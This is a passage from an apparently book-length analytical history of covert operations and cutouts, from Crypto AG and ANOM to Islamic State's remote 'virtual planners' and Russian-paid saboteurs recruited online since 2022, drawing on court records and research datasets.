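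Dobson treats the affair as an ethical failure because the services sent salesmen into dangerous countries without telling them or their families about the risk. It was also a practical failure, because Bühler's ignorance protected the secret while he was in prison but gave him good reason to be angry, which endangered the secret as soon as he got out.

The affair badly frightened the BND. Germany had reunified and wanted closer ties with its European partners. The operation was spying on some of them, so the Germans, unlike the Americans, had to worry about how their neighbours would react. Crypto AG had also stopped making the profits that the BND had used to fund other work. In 1993 the BND agreed to sell its half to the CIA for about $17 million, and handed over the shares in June 1994.

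### What Switzerland knew

The Swiss police investigated Crypto AG twice and found nothing they could use. In 1977 the company's former head of research, evidently Frutiger, told them through army contacts that German and American intelligence owned the firm and were weakening the machines it exported. Army signals specialists suggested obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. They got one only in 1982, and a year later they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though they noticed that the circuits did not match the user manual.

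In 1994, after Bühler went public, the police questioned him again along with 20 other current and former staff, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any tampering, and the others had just heard rumours. The police traced Crypto AG's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. In 1997, at the company's request, they sent it a letter summarizing their fruitless inquiry.

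GPDel found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that the CIA and BND owned Crypto AG. When the police asked, the service replied that it had no indication of any foreign service behind the firm. It wanted to learn how the weak ciphers worked so that it could read foreign messages itself, and it later got this information reliably with American consent.

The committee concluded in November 2020 that Switzerland therefore shared responsibility for what the company did. It considered the cooperation legal but criticized the service for keeping it from ministers. No defence minister heard about it until 2019. In 2017, the service's director had declined to accept a written note about it.

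*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) found that, as far as the investigating committee could establish, Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, but another Swiss company did. It identifies that company as Omnisec, citing the Swiss broadcaster SRF. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA owned Omnisec too.

### Why it lasted until 2018

In 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had probably rigged Crypto AG's machines. The newspaper had notes from a 1975 meeting at Motorola that listed an NSA cryptographer by name. She and a CIA colleague had posed as consultants from Intercom Associates but used their real names. Crypto AG's chief executive dismissed the story as "pure invention". At least half a dozen governments suspended or cancelled contracts around this time, yet the CIA kept the company for more than two decades longer.

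Proof was hard to get because bearer shares hid the owner, the flaws looked like mistakes, and the agencies had removed some of the evidence. In 1982 a CIA officer spent several days going through Hagelin's papers with his permission, while visitors were told the officer was a historian. Kornbluh (2020), in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, adds that the NSA moved to lock away papers that Friedman had left to a library.

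Customers who wanted to leave Crypto AG also had few safe alternatives. Egypt eventually switched to an Austrian supplier, which the BND also controlled. The independent Swiss firm Gretag made machines whose messages the NSA could rarely read, and Crypto AG's owners responded by cutting prices and running a smear campaign against Gretag.

Several outsiders who knew or guessed the truth gained from keeping quiet, so they had little reason to warn Iran or Argentina. Swedish intelligence had known from early on, Britain received some of the results, and the Swiss used the flaws themselves.

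Some customers, especially poorer countries, never got round to replacing their machines, which may explain much of the operation's last twenty years. According to the CIA history, by the mid-1990s Crypto AG would have gone bankrupt without American money. The operation's survival until 2018 therefore makes it look more successful than it was. Its best period ran from about 1970 to 1990, when the machines at times supplied around 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

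The Soviet Union and China protected themselves by never buying from Crypto AG, because they distrusted its Western connections. They could act on suspicion without proof because they could make their own cipher machines.

### Foundations that passed on CIA money

The CIA set up foundations, which existed mostly on paper, to pay people who would have refused a government grant. These gave money to genuine foundations, which passed it on to student groups, unions and magazines. The recipients saw a respectable donor with real trustees and a record of other gifts.

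Excluding the giant Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations, the Church Committee counted 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations made between 1963 and 1966. The CIA funded all or part of at least 108 of them, about 15%, including nearly half of the grants for international activities.

The scheme first became public by accident in 1964, when Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, was investigating whether foundations abused their tax exemptions. He announced at a public hearing that the CIA had used the J. M. Kaplan Fund, a genuine New York foundation, as a channel, and he named eight other foundations that had given money to the fund. After a private talk with officials, he dropped the subject, and most of the press did too.

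The eight foundations' names stayed in the public record. When *Ramparts* exposed the CIA's funding of the National Student Association in 1967, reporters looked up the foundations' tax filings and followed the grants to one organization after another. The CIA had made the same mistake as Moscow with its couriers in Berlin by using a few channels for many otherwise unconnected recipients. A foundation also has to tell the tax authorities where its money goes, which Crypto AG's Liechtenstein owner never had to do.

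### A phone company for criminals

The FBI secretly ran ANOM, a company that sold encrypted phones to organized criminals from 2018 to 2021. In 2018 the FBI closed Phantom Secure, a company that sold similar phones. An informant who was developing a successor offered it to the bureau in the hope of a lighter sentence. Each phone secretly sent a copy of every message to a server where police could read it.

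The informant introduced the phones to distributors who had sold earlier brands, and the distributors sold them to people they trusted. They knew they were helping criminals hide from the police and were wrong only about whom they were working for, so this was a false flag in the same sense as Jack King's. They earned ordinary commissions, recruited further sellers and sincerely recommended the phones, more convincingly than an FBI agent could have. American prosecutors later charged 17 people with running or distributing for the network.

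ANOM also gained users when police broke up Sky Global, a rival phone company, in March 2021. Its active users grew from about 3,000 to about 9,000 within weeks. That month an anonymous blogger warned that the phones were sending data to suspicious servers, but the post soon disappeared. The police ended the operation themselves in June, after collecting about 27 million messages, and announced more than 800 arrests.

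### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded within minutes of one another. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed more than thirty people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the pager attack.

The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese manufacturer, which said it had licensed its name to BAC Consulting, a small company in Budapest. *The New York Times*, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front, one of at least three companies used to hide who made the pagers. According to the report, BAC also supplied ordinary pagers to ordinary clients. BAC's chief executive said she was only an intermediary, and how much she knew remains unclear.

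Two retired Mossad officers told *60 Minutes* that neither Gold Apollo nor the saleswoman who offered the pagers to Hezbollah had known who they were dealing with. Hezbollah already knew and trusted the saleswoman. Like ANOM's distributors, she brought a reputation that the real principal could not have built for itself.

A front company can deliver a bomb only once, because the explosion exposes it. The companies behind the pagers lost their cover when the pagers exploded, and reporters were at BAC's registered address in Budapest within a day. Crypto AG could serve its owners for decades because the secret function of its machines had no visible effect.

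### What a real business provides

Crypto AG paid well and kept a small sailboat on Lake Zug for its staff. These were normal benefits at a prosperous Swiss firm, so unlike the SBU's bonus to the lorry driver, they didn't arouse suspicion. They also gave employees who did become suspicious a reason to stay. Caflisch, who left in 1995, recalled that "you had to leave or you had to accept it". Spörndli stayed for 16 years, telling himself that it might be better if the Americans knew what dictators were doing. He later called this a cheap excuse.

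A working company also has ordinary reasons for odd requests. An engineer whose boss rejects a better cipher can blame export rules, costs or a stubborn consultant. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the odds of something sinister start at 1 to 10,000, but that each oddity is only twice as likely in a secretly controlled firm as in an honest one. The probability is then about 9% after ten independent oddities and 77% after fifteen. A business can therefore reveal far more clues before people suspect it than a stranger offering a single odd job can, but people who work there for years and understand the product will probably become suspicious eventually, as many of the engineers at Crypto AG did.

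Real customers are harder still to imitate. They pay the bills and carry the product into places no agent could reach. Each also takes the others' purchases as a sign that somebody has checked the product. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought Crypto AG's international business in 2018. He had heard the rumours about the CIA, but he knew governments were still buying the machines and assumed those governments had tested them thoroughly. In July 2020, five months after the story broke, his company was preparing to dismiss 83 of its 85 employees.

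## Directing attackers remotely through encrypted apps

In the mid-2010s, members of Islamic State, the jihadist group that then ruled much of Syria and Iraq, directed attackers on other continents with little more than an internet connection and encrypted messaging apps, whereas a front company takes money and often years to build. *ISIL's Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017) describes how the group assigned each of these "virtual planners" a region based on his nationality and languages, and some still had contacts in their regions.

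Unlike the lorry drivers in Operation Spiderweb, the recruits knew they were preparing an attack, and they believed they were doing it for Islamic State. A planner therefore needed no cover story, but he could use only people who already supported the cause or were close to doing so. These cases are good evidence of what a planner can direct recruits to do from a distance, but not of how well he could hide the purpose from them.

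### From first contact to attack

Recruits often contacted planners first. Emanuel Lutchman, a 25-year-old in Rochester, New York, found a planner's contact details in an Islamic State document and wrote to him on 25 December 2015, hoping to join the group abroad. The planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, replied from Syria that Lutchman should first prove himself with an attack at home on New Year's Eve. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) reconstructs this and similar cases from American court filings. Several other recruits had hoped to travel, and planners redirected them to attacks at home as the journey became more dangerous.

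The planner then built trust through frequent private messages, creating what Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman call "remote intimacy". A planner could answer one person's doubts as they came up, whereas earlier propagandists posted sermons and hoped that somebody would act on them. An American jihadist in Somalia even passed on an interpretation of a dream to Elton Simpson, who later attacked a Muhammad cartoon contest in Garland, Texas. The approach didn't always work. A Minnesota man refused when two planners asked him to carry out an attack.

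Planners did not always choose the target. Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker in Syria, gave an Ohio man the name and address of an American soldier to kill. Al-Sudani suggested only the date to Lutchman, who picked the restaurant himself. Both planners asked for a video before the attack, so that Islamic State could claim it.

As an attack approached, the planner's main job was to keep the recruit from backing out. When Lutchman wavered, al-Sudani reassured him. In Germany in 2016, a planner was still messaging a teenager minutes before the boy attacked train passengers with an axe. The planner had urged him to use a car instead, but the boy had no driving licence and wouldn't wait.

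Investigators often can't tell how much the planner contributed. On the day of the Garland attack in May 2015, one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with somebody overseas, reportedly Hussain. The FBI could not read them, so it could not tell whether that person was giving the gunman orders or just encouraging him.

### Rachid Kassim's contacts in France

Rachid Kassim, a French member of Islamic State, addressed his followers through a Telegram channel. According to Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, he is thought to have been behind more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016.

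In July 2016, two young men killed an 85-year-old priest in northern France. According to the French investigative file, they were strangers until a planner introduced them online and arranged for them to meet, days before the murder. Rukmini Callimachi reported this in an investigation for *The New York Times*, which Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *Not 'lone wolves' after all* (2017). Intelligence records she obtained link the same planner to a group of women who tried to blow up a car near Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris that September. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman identify the women's planner as Kassim.

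One of the women, 23-year-old Sarah Hervouët, had been preparing a separate attack in the south-east. On Kassim's orders she wrote a will and farewell letters and filmed a pledge of allegiance. He wanted her to attack police officers who would then shoot her, but she lost her nerve. Kassim put her in touch with two women who were planning an attack in Paris. The car bomb failed, and the police arrested the group, one of whom stabbed an officer.

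Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman see this as a sign that a planner could adapt quickly. It also shows how little he could enforce, because when Hervouët refused her first role, he had to find her another. Kassim also brought strangers together, which a cutout is meant to prevent, so they could identify one another after an arrest.

### The Hyderabad cell

Al-Sudani also directed Mohammed Ibrahim Yazdani, a 30-year-old engineer in Hyderabad, India. Yazdani had found him by searching Twitter for Islamic State hashtags. For months al-Sudani tried to help him reach Syria, but Yazdani could not get a visa for Greece or Turkey, and al-Sudani eventually told him to work for the group in India.

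Shortly before an airstrike killed him in April 2016, al-Sudani handed Yazdani over to another planner, whom Yazdani knew only by a screen name. Indian officials think the new planner was Indian because he spoke fluent Hindi. The handover worked, and Yazdani recruited relatives and friends into a cell of eight.

The new planner arranged at least four deliveries. At the end of May, Yazdani and another man drove about 200 miles overnight and found two pistols and 20 bullets in a bag hanging from a tree. The pistols were rusty, so the planner sent the men 600 miles in another direction to leave money for replacements. All communication with the arms seller went through the planner, who was therefore a cutout as well as a handler. After their arrest, the men could tell the police nothing about the seller and couldn't even confirm the planner's nationality.

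The cell was much less secure. Its members could not follow the video instructions for making explosives, and they discussed their failures by phone as attempts to "cook the rice". The police were listening and arrested them on 29 June, about 17 months after the online contact began.

The planner had made Yazdani use several messaging apps, so that anyone who got into one account would see only part of the correspondence. But the men confessed and gave up their passwords. An Indian investigator told Callimachi that this was the only reason officials uncovered the full extent of the plot.

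The men's families deny there was a plot and accuse the authorities of planting evidence. Much of the published story rests on what the suspects said under interrogation, but Callimachi's team independently found a handwritten pledge to Islamic State on a file-sharing site. Its wording and approximate upload date matched Yazdani's account, and Indian investigators hadn't known it was still online.

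### How common remote direction was

Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman argued from examples and gave no overall count, but other researchers have counted plots. For Europe, the standard source is Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*. They found online instruction from Islamic State's networks in 19 of 38 plots. Zammit (2018), in *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, explains that others use 16 because three of the 19 involved people who had already fought abroad, so their link to the group was not purely virtual. Zammit also made his own count for Australia.

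| Region and period | Islamic State plots | Remotely directed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, January 2014 to October 2016 | 38 | 16 | 42% |
| United States, March 2014 to March 2017 | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| Australia, 2014 to 2017 | 19 | 5 | 26% |

The American row comes from Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, who counted any plot in which someone communicated digitally with a planner. That test is loose enough that their eight plots include that of a Pennsylvania man whose contacts with planners, by their account, were about helping other people travel to Syria. The 21% is therefore the share of plots in which someone was in touch with a planner, and the share that planners directed must be smaller.

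The worldwide figures are also hard to reconcile. Zammit reports that Kim Cragin and Ari Weil counted 51 remotely planned plots between 2014 and 2017, only 17 of them in the West, but the table lists 29 in just three Western regions.

### Did the planners make attacks more dangerous?

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens called this outsourcing of terrorism "a game changer". The political scientist John Mueller disagreed in the October 2017 issue of the same journal, *CTC Sentinel*. He described the Hyderabad plot as an almost comic failure in which the plotters had rusty pistols, could not make a bomb and told the police everything.

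Mueller mainly argued that the planners had little control over their recruits and could not judge them from afar. Lutchman had spent most of the previous ten years in prison and had stopped taking medication for a mental illness. He had no money, and the owner of the restaurant he meant to attack had repeatedly chased him away for begging. A handler who met him in person would probably have noticed some of this.

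In the seven American cases Mueller examined, the plotted attacks killed only attackers. In Europe he found only one fatal attack, the murder of the priest, in which online coaching had clearly played a substantial part. Three attacks caused most of Europe's terrorism deaths between 2014 and 2016. Islamic State had trained and sent the attackers in two of them, and no evidence had emerged that the attacker in the third, in Nice, had communicated with terrorists abroad.

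Plots that received more help from abroad could still fail. In 2017 Islamic State sent bomb components from Turkey to a group of brothers in Sydney who planned to bomb an airliner. Another brother was one of its commanders in Syria. Lebanon's interior minister said the luggage was over the airline's weight limit, and Australian police said airport security would have found the device anyway.

Later evidence mostly supports Mueller on the results. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, found that 89% of 57 remotely directed plots between 2014 and 2020 failed, leaving about six successes, most of which used simple weapons such as knives and vehicles. Cragin and Weil (2018), in *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, also judged that remotely planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than those by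 returning foreign fighters. But they thought attacks in Southeast Asia might be a warning of what was to come.

A high failure rate is partly normal for terrorism. According to *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. So about 42% of plots reached the point of an attack, and some of those attacks must have failed too. Remotely directed plots still seem to have failed more often than usual, although the two datasets cover different periods and don't measure quite the same thing.

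Islamic State also lost very little when plots failed. Indian officials believed that one planner was in touch with more than 800 people in India. If nearly all of them did nothing, he had lost some time, and the group could claim any attack that succeeded. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens stressed how little the group risked compared with what it could gain, and Mueller's count of botched plots doesn't really address that point.

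The planners themselves were often killed, though. They advertised online so that recruits could find them, which also helped American and British intelligence find them. By mid-2016 airstrikes had killed Hussain, al-Sudani and others. Dass reports that the number of remotely planned plots fell sharply after 2016, as Islamic State lost planners and then territory.

### Islamic State Khorasan

Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, Islamic State Khorasan, later revived the method. Dass describes a change from a few well-known planners to a looser network of people whose real names are often unknown. Such a network is presumably harder to disrupt by killing individuals.

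In *The Islamic State's Khorasan Province*, Krause (2025) identifies seven plots in Europe between 2020 and 2024 linked to the branch, mostly guided through Telegram. None led to an attack. In the first, a planner in Syria persuaded five Tajik men in Germany to stop preparing an attack in Tajikistan and consider attacking American bases in Germany instead. In 2022 a 16-year-old in Germany received bomb-making instructions from Afghanistan but struggled with the materials and switched to a knife. The police arrested him before he could use it. Two Afghans who planned to attack the area outside Sweden's parliament in 2024 failed to buy guns.

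Courts convicted the suspects in those three cases. In two others, prosecutors either dropped the charge of planning an attack or never brought one, and in one of these the link abroad is also unclear. Krause found no published trial outcome for the remaining two. Some of the seven may therefore not have been real plots. Khorasan's activity in Europe fell in 2025.

On 22 March 2024, four Tajik men killed more than 130 people at the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow. In April 2026, a US jury convicted Mohammad Sharifullah, an Afghan member of Islamic State Khorasan, of conspiring to support the group, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts ISIS-K Terrorist for Role in the Abbey Gate Bombing*. A US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison that September. The Insider's *U.S. sentences militant who instructed terrorists in Moscow's 2024 Crocus City Hall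 attack* (2026) reports, citing the US Justice Department, that he passed weapons instructions to the attackers and stayed in contact with them throughout the attack.

If the Justice Department is right, remote direction can contribute to a mass killing. But the attackers apparently had help on the ground too. Dass links them to a wider network in Dagestan, in southern Russia, where raids turned up weapons and explosives. American intelligence had also detected the plot and warned Russia beforehand.

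One attacker said in an interrogation video that a preacher had contacted him on Telegram and offered him money. Statements made in custody are weak evidence, but if this one is true, he was recruited online for money, like the saboteurs Russia and others have hired since 2022.

### Undercover officers at both ends

A planner and a recruit who had never met could do little to verify each other's identity. They also had no chance to agree in person on a security check like the ones wartime radio operators used. Police officers and informants could therefore pose as either.

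People working for the FBI often posed as fellow plotters. All three of Lutchman's supposed accomplices did so, and they supplied the $40 he needed to buy a machete and other items. Al-Sudani introduced Mohamed Jalloh, a former member of the Virginia National Guard, to a man he believed was a supporter in the United States. The man was an FBI informant, and the recommendation from an Islamic State planner helped the FBI gain Jalloh's trust. Jalloh received an 11-year sentence.

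Mueller counted informants or undercover agents in five of the seven American cases. The share may be lower among remotely directed plots in general, because plots the FBI had penetrated were more likely to end up in court. Still, Mueller saw that the officers had a large advantage over the planners, because the officers knew the area and could turn up in person.

Officers could also pose as Islamic State itself, the kind of false flag Eric Roberts used in wartime London. Doing this online takes far fewer props, since an officer may need only an account. Prosecutors say that in May 2026 a Californian named Elias Shamsaldeen sent about $1,590 to what he thought was a fund for Islamic State drone attacks on American troops. International Business Times UK's *Three Americans Charged With Funding ISIS To Kill US Soldiers With Drones* reports that the money went to an undercover FBI account. The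 Jerusalem Post's *Man who plotted attack on alleged IDF soldier pleads guilty* reports that another Californian, Ammaad Akhtar, met his supposed contact, an undercover agent, handed over $400 and two loaded guns, and later pleaded guilty.

An officer in this position can also end up encouraging a real attack. A few days before the Garland shooting, an undercover FBI agent wrote "Tear up Texas" to one of the attackers. The US government later argued that this was not incitement.

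Outsiders can also be fooled. Zammit had tentatively counted a 2016 plot in Sydney as one of Islamic State's, because reports suggested the plotter had received instructions from abroad. It became clear at the 2018 sentencing that both of the plotter's overseas contacts were undercover police officers, and Zammit cut his Australian total from six to five.

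## Paid saboteurs recruited online since 2022

Since 2022 Russia has recruited saboteurs through the same kinds of apps that Islamic State's virtual planners used, but it pays them, so they don't have to believe in its cause. Its intermediaries hire somebody online for one or a few jobs, such as photographing a railway or burning a warehouse, and then move on. The press calls these people "disposable agents". Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026) points out that some of them work for the same network more than once, so neither that name nor the less dismissive "one-off agents" is quite accurate.

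### Why Russia hires outsiders

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers who worked there under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports figures from the risk firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64% of recorded incidents in Europe before 2022 but have carried out fewer than one in ten since 2024. Dragonfly thinks the expulsions forced Moscow to outsource the work.

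Russia would probably have good reason to keep hiring strangers even if it got its embassy posts back. An officer sent from Moscow may end up in a foreign prison, where he is lost to his service and is evidence against it. A hired stranger costs a few hundred or a few thousand euros and knows very little.

The chain usually has four links. An officer, often from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, chooses the target and provides the money. An intermediary, whom recruits may know only as a Telegram account, passes the job to a local organiser, who finds somebody to go to the target. Each has reason to pass on less than he knows, because a recruit who learns that he is working for Russia may refuse, ask for more money or go to the police.

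### The warehouse fire in London

*Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the sentencing remarks of a judge at Britain's Central Criminal Court, describes such a chain person by person. Dylan Earl was a drug dealer of about 20 who lived with his parents in Leicester. In June 2023 he joined a Telegram channel for supporters of the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company that the Russian leadership took under its direct control that month. He was soon in touch with two accounts, "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike", which offered him money for "missions". A pro-Wagner channel with more than 500,000 subscribers published at least eight advertisements in 2023 and 2024 asking people in Europe to write to Privet Bot.

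The first target was a warehouse in Leyton, east London, where two firms handled goods for Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment. On 20 March 2024 Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact who worked at Gatwick airport. Reeves passed it to Nii Kojo Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver through his mother. They picked up petrol on the way, and late that night Rose lit the fire while Mensah streamed it live to Earl.

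| Person | Part in the arson | Money | What he knew that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Took the job from Privet Bot | Said he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency | That it was for Wagner, and why |
| Reeves | Recruited Mensah | Said he was to get £8,000 | That it was arson, supposedly against a "bad person" |
| Mensah | Put the team together and filmed | Said Reeves offered him £20,000 | That it was arson |
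| Rose and Asmena | Lit the fire; waited in the car | Not stated | That it was arson |
| The driver | Drove | Not stated | The jury acquitted him of knowing involvement |

Prosecutors accepted that nobody below Earl knew the purpose until afterwards. But the men in the car knew they were committing a serious crime, unlike the women in Kuala Lumpur, if the women's account is true. The men were only mistaken or ignorant about what the crime was for.

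Eight fire engines and sixty firefighters attended. Nobody was hurt, although there were flats a few metres away and a lorry driver stayed to fight the flames. The fire caused about £1.3 million in damage. Wagner's people thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee, and Mensah and Reeves spent weeks chasing Earl for money. There is no evidence that Mensah was ever paid.

Learning more after the fire did not deter the people in the chain. Reeves discovered that Earl was working for Wagner, boasted about it to a friend and recruited Mensah again. The new target was Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian dissident who owned a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair. Earl and Reeves discussed burning or bombing the premises and kidnapping him. Reeves later said he had only pretended to go along with Earl to get his money, and the judge accepted that this may have been part of his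 motive. Mensah also knew the background by the time of the new plan, and he was still willing to consider the work.

Information also leaked outside the plot. Ashton Evans, who bought cocaine from Earl, had no part in the arson, but by the night of the fire he knew more about it than the man who lit it, because Earl had sent him part of the warehouse's postcode three days beforehand and told him about Wagner.

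Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and Reeves and Mensah the following week. They arrested Rose and Asmena on 1 August. The judge, Bobbie Cheema-Grubb, observed that no Russian was ever at risk of capture.

The defence argued that men who did not know about a terrorist purpose should not get longer sentences because of it. Cheema-Grubb disagreed. She compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case without asking what is in it. If the case turns out to hold medicine for a gravely ill person, the theft is a more serious crime. The men's ignorance made the terrorist connection count less against them, but it still counted. A separate provision on crimes for a foreign power applies only if the offender knew or ought to have known of that power's involvement, and for the arson she applied it only to Earl. Earl received 17 years in custody and six on licence. Rose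 and Asmena, who had known nothing about Wagner, received between eight and ten years each.

### 151 incidents and 172 people

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch think tank, and the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC keep the most useful public data on these cases. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France. The count includes only incidents that the researchers can confidently attribute to Moscow, based on a finished investigation or other evidence, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). Because attribution is slow, the latest months are always undercounted. Of the 41 incidents added in the February update, 29 had happened before the summer of 2025.

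The data also cover 172 people involved, about 95% of whom had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Serving officers appeared in only one case, and people with ties to the services in nine others. Money was the main motive for nearly everyone, including most of those who sympathized with the Kremlin. About a quarter had criminal records, and eleven were under 18. About half had travelled to the target country just for the job, usually for pay of a few hundred euros.

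Recruiters often began with a very simple task for very little money, then offered more serious tasks for more pay, in some cases up to a major arson or a bombing. The first task shows the handler, for little money, whether the recruit turns up, and it leaves the recruit with something to hide. Each further task also gives the recruit another chance to notice what kind of employer he has. By the time of a large fire, he presumably knows that he is working for criminals or worse, and the handler is relying more on his willingness than on his ignorance.

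About 90% of the 172 acted with at least one other person, although the word "disposable" suggests a loner. That figure may be too high for saboteurs as a whole, because the data cover only people who were identified, and groups are easier to catch. Suppose police are three times as likely to identify a saboteur who works with others as one who works alone. The 9-to-1 ratio in the data would then correspond to a real ratio of 3 to 1, and the true share would be 75%. The 95% figure has a similar weakness, since trained officers are presumably better at getting away. People who turned down an offer, or took an advance and did nothing, are unlikely to appear in the data at all.

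Nobody knows how many Russian operations are missing from ICCT's count. ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years, while Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, including sightings of unidentified drones. Most of the 320 could be unsolved Russian operations, or they could be ordinary crimes and hobbyists' drones.

Motives are hard to classify even after a trial. ICCT lists Earl's group among its 26 "believers", people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance. The judge, Cheema-Grubb, who had read his messages and heard the evidence, attributed his conduct to "simple and ugly greed" and thought his enthusiasm for Russia might have been role play. Three of the men in his group did not know that Russia was involved when they set the fire. I would trust the court's assessment over ICCT's.

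*Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) was still citing the February totals in October, but there are newer figures. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, found that Russia-linked sabotage in Europe rose by 16% in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). The same study found that unskilled recruits still carry out most operations, but that a semi-skilled group has begun to use explosives in more complicated ways, according to the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews. Dragonfly reports a much larger rise of 62%, but for "hybrid attacks", a wider category.

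### Parcels that caught fire

In 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania ignited at DHL warehouses in Germany, Poland and Britain. Lrytas, citing the EU's judicial agency Eurojust, reports that the parcel in Germany caught fire in the sorting centre at Leipzig airport shortly before it was due to be loaded onto a plane. Current and former CIA officials told The Washington Post they thought the parcels might be trial runs for attacks on cargo flights to the United States and Canada.

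People recruited on Telegram helped move the parcels between the Baltic states and Poland for almost a month, according to a reconstruction by the central European outlet VSquare and its partners. The DHL staff who then carried the parcels were entirely unwitting, since nobody had recruited them and they were doing their normal jobs.

By March 2026 investigators had identified 22 suspects in Lithuania and Poland who they believe worked for the GRU. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2025) reports that the man accused of directing the sabotage from abroad is also wanted over arson attacks in Warsaw and Vilnius. If the accusation is right, the GRU used one person to run several operations that could have been kept separate, as Moscow's wartime networks also did.

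The parcels are the best evidence that one-off agents can contribute to something far worse than a warehouse fire. But besides the hired couriers, the plot needed someone to make working devices and plan a route through several countries.

### The recruiter called "Dios"

In September 2026, four European broadcasters published an investigation of another network that operated mainly through Spanish speakers. DW's *Cuban dance teacher ordered EU sabotage attacks from Russia* (2026) identifies the recruiter, who called himself "Dios" (God), as Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a teacher of Latin dance in northern Russia. In 2024, accounts linked to him advertised on Telegram for photographers in Poland, Cubans living in Russia, and Latin Americans with military experience. The accounts offered the last group $1,500 plus a bonus for each operation.

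One recruit, Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa, was a former Colombian soldier from a family of indebted coffee farmers. He was asking in a Facebook group about joining the Ukrainian army when Dios offered him "special tasks" in Europe instead. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* summarizes what followed. Dios booked Murillo's flights and accommodation, and the two never met. In July 2024, once Murillo was in Bucharest, he received a satellite picture marking two targets, a waste-processing plant and an oil well. Dios told him to photograph both and then burn them. Romanian authorities detained him after he had taken photographs but before he set any fires.

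Murillo said he had never intended to burn anything, had only wanted a way to reach Ukraine and did not know who he was working for. A court sentenced him to six years for attempted sabotage. He had obvious reasons to make these claims, but his plan to fight for Ukraine makes it fairly plausible that he would not knowingly have worked for Russia.

The broadcasters traced at least a dozen recruits and targets in four countries over four months. In September 2024 two men brought incendiary materials to a firm in Šiauliai, Lithuania, that makes radio-monitoring equipment for the Ukrainian army, but they fled when passers-by appeared, and police detained them in Riga the same day. Five days later a second pair tried again and left believing that they had succeeded, but LRT (2026) reports that the equipment had not caught fire. Police also detained a Cuban who arrived the next day, allegedly to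 inspect the damage. According to Euromaidan Press' *Lithuania exposes GRU sabotage network that targeted factories in four NATO countries* (2026), police said that people in Russia with links to the GRU had given the instructions.

Russian handlers have also tried to get people to act for reasons of their own. ICCT reports that after a one-off agent failed to burn down a house, handlers offered a reward for burning it down in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. ICCT does not say whether anyone accepted. People running Russian-backed channels also posed as British right-wing extremists and offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. This crude form of false-flag recruitment needs no forged papers or long acquaintance, but the handler can't be sure that an angry stranger will do what he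 has been asked.

### Iran's recruits in Israel

Iran has used much the same method in Israel. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, says prosecutors indicted 25 Israelis and foreign residents in 2025 for spying for Iran, and that the service thwarted 120 incidents, according to The Jerusalem Post. It also reports that the number of plots rose by 400% in 2024 and by another 400% in 2025. Taken literally, this means there were 25 times as many plots in 2025 as in 2023. If those plots are the same thing as the 120 incidents, there were only about five in 2023.

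At least 60 Israelis were charged with spying for Iran between October 2023 and May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*. A month later, New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), citing *Haaretz*, reported at least 70 arrests. Nearly all the suspects had met their handlers on social media, mostly Telegram, and received cryptocurrency. Most were young and poor, and none had access to classified information.

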